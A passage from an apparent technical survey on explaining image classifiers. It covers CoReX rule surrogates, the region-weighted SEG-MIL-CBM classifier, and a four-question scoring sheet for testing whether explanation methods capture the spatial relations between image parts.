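CoReX contrasts a misclassified image with one of the learned rules, often the one that covers the most images, by listing the concepts and relations that the rule requires and the image lacks. To find out whether adding a missing relation would change the network's answer, the researcher still has to edit the image and run the network again.

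These edits are easiest with generated shapes, since the program can redraw the image with one coordinate changed. Each edit to a photograph needs the cut-and-paste control from the previous section.

### Region-level concepts in a recent classifier

Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, built a classifier, SEG-MIL-CBM, whose explanation is part of its calculation. Existing networks choose likely concepts for an image, find them and outline the regions. The classifier encodes each region separately and scores it for each class:

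class score = Σᵢ αᵢ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the evidence from region i, and αᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. The explanation lists the regions that contributed most and the concepts found in them.

The score has no term for a pair of regions. If the encoder receives each region cut out of its surroundings, swapping two regions doesn't change the score, and the classifier should get 50% on a balanced dataset with the same parts in both classes. If each region keeps its place in an otherwise blank frame, the classifier could add "A is high" to "B is low" and often classify correctly, but the explanation would still list two regions without the relation between them. A region that contains a whole face could also hide the layout inside a single concept.

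Eisenberg and colleagues tested whether the classifier relied on misleading backgrounds. On Waterbirds, which places land and water birds on land and water backgrounds, the classifier was 72.0% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 65.1% for the best comparable concept-based model. They also removed regions from bird photographs in order of importance, and the classifier's ranking did at least as well as the alternatives. Removing a region tests whether it matters to the classifier, and swapping two important regions would similarly test whether their layout matters.

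### A scoring sheet

Clark and colleagues cite a survey that found one in three papers on explanation methods relied only on anecdotal examples. A single overall score is not much better for assessing layout, because a method can find every part and still misreport the relation between them. The sheet below records four results separately.

| Question | Measurement | Necessary control |
|---|---|---|
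| Does the method find the parts? | Overlap with the part masks, and the share of images in which it finds every relevant part | An edge filter |
| Does it report that layout matters? | Whether it reports layout for classifiers that use it and not for those that don't | A classifier that depends on joint brightness, as in XOR |
| Does it name the right relation? | Share of moved-part images for which it correctly predicts whether the answer changes | Moves on which "above", "left of" and absolute position give different predictions |
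| Does it agree with the classifier when the classifier is wrong? | Share of the classifier's mistakes that the surrogate reproduces | A rule that always gives the true label |

A heatmap can do well on the first question but can't be used to answer the third. An interaction term can help with the second, although it fails the brightness control. A concept score can help with the second and third if the example pictures differ only in layout and the researcher tests single-part positions too. A rule surrogate can be scored on all four.

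Answering the second question requires classifiers whose strategies are known, such as small programs that use the true part positions. Otherwise, a method could score perfectly on a dataset of rearranged faces by outputting "layout matters" every time.

For a method that finds parts and then names the relation between them, the researcher should report accuracy both for all images and for those in which the method found the parts. Suppose it finds both parts in 64 of 100 images and names the right relation in 58 of those. Its accuracy is 58% for all images but 91% for the images in which it found both parts. The first figure shows how useful the method is now, and the second shows that better part detection would help more than a better rule learner.

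Measuring agreement on the classifier's mistakes is the most direct way to detect a surrogate that has learned the task instead of the classifier. In the test with half the faces moved, the position classifier wrongly rejects every normal face that has moved. The relation rule accepts all of these faces, so it reproduces 0% of the mistakes despite its fidelity of 75%, while the absolute-position rule reproduces 100%.

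CoReX's rules for the Adience test faces would score well here, since they reproduced nearly all of the network's mistakes. The one exception among the rules for female faces seems to be a man whom the network labelled female but whom no rule covered. On this sheet, that case counts as a failure to explain the network's answer. Finzel and colleagues treat such a case as a useful sign of abnormal behaviour by the network, which is reasonable for finding images to inspect.

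The last row is informative only if the classifier makes enough mistakes. The classifier made none on CoReX's Picasso test sample, so the row would be blank. Moving the faces, reversing a position cue or adding unfamiliar parts can produce more mistakes. The surrogate should then predict the classifier's answers to those images without further learning.
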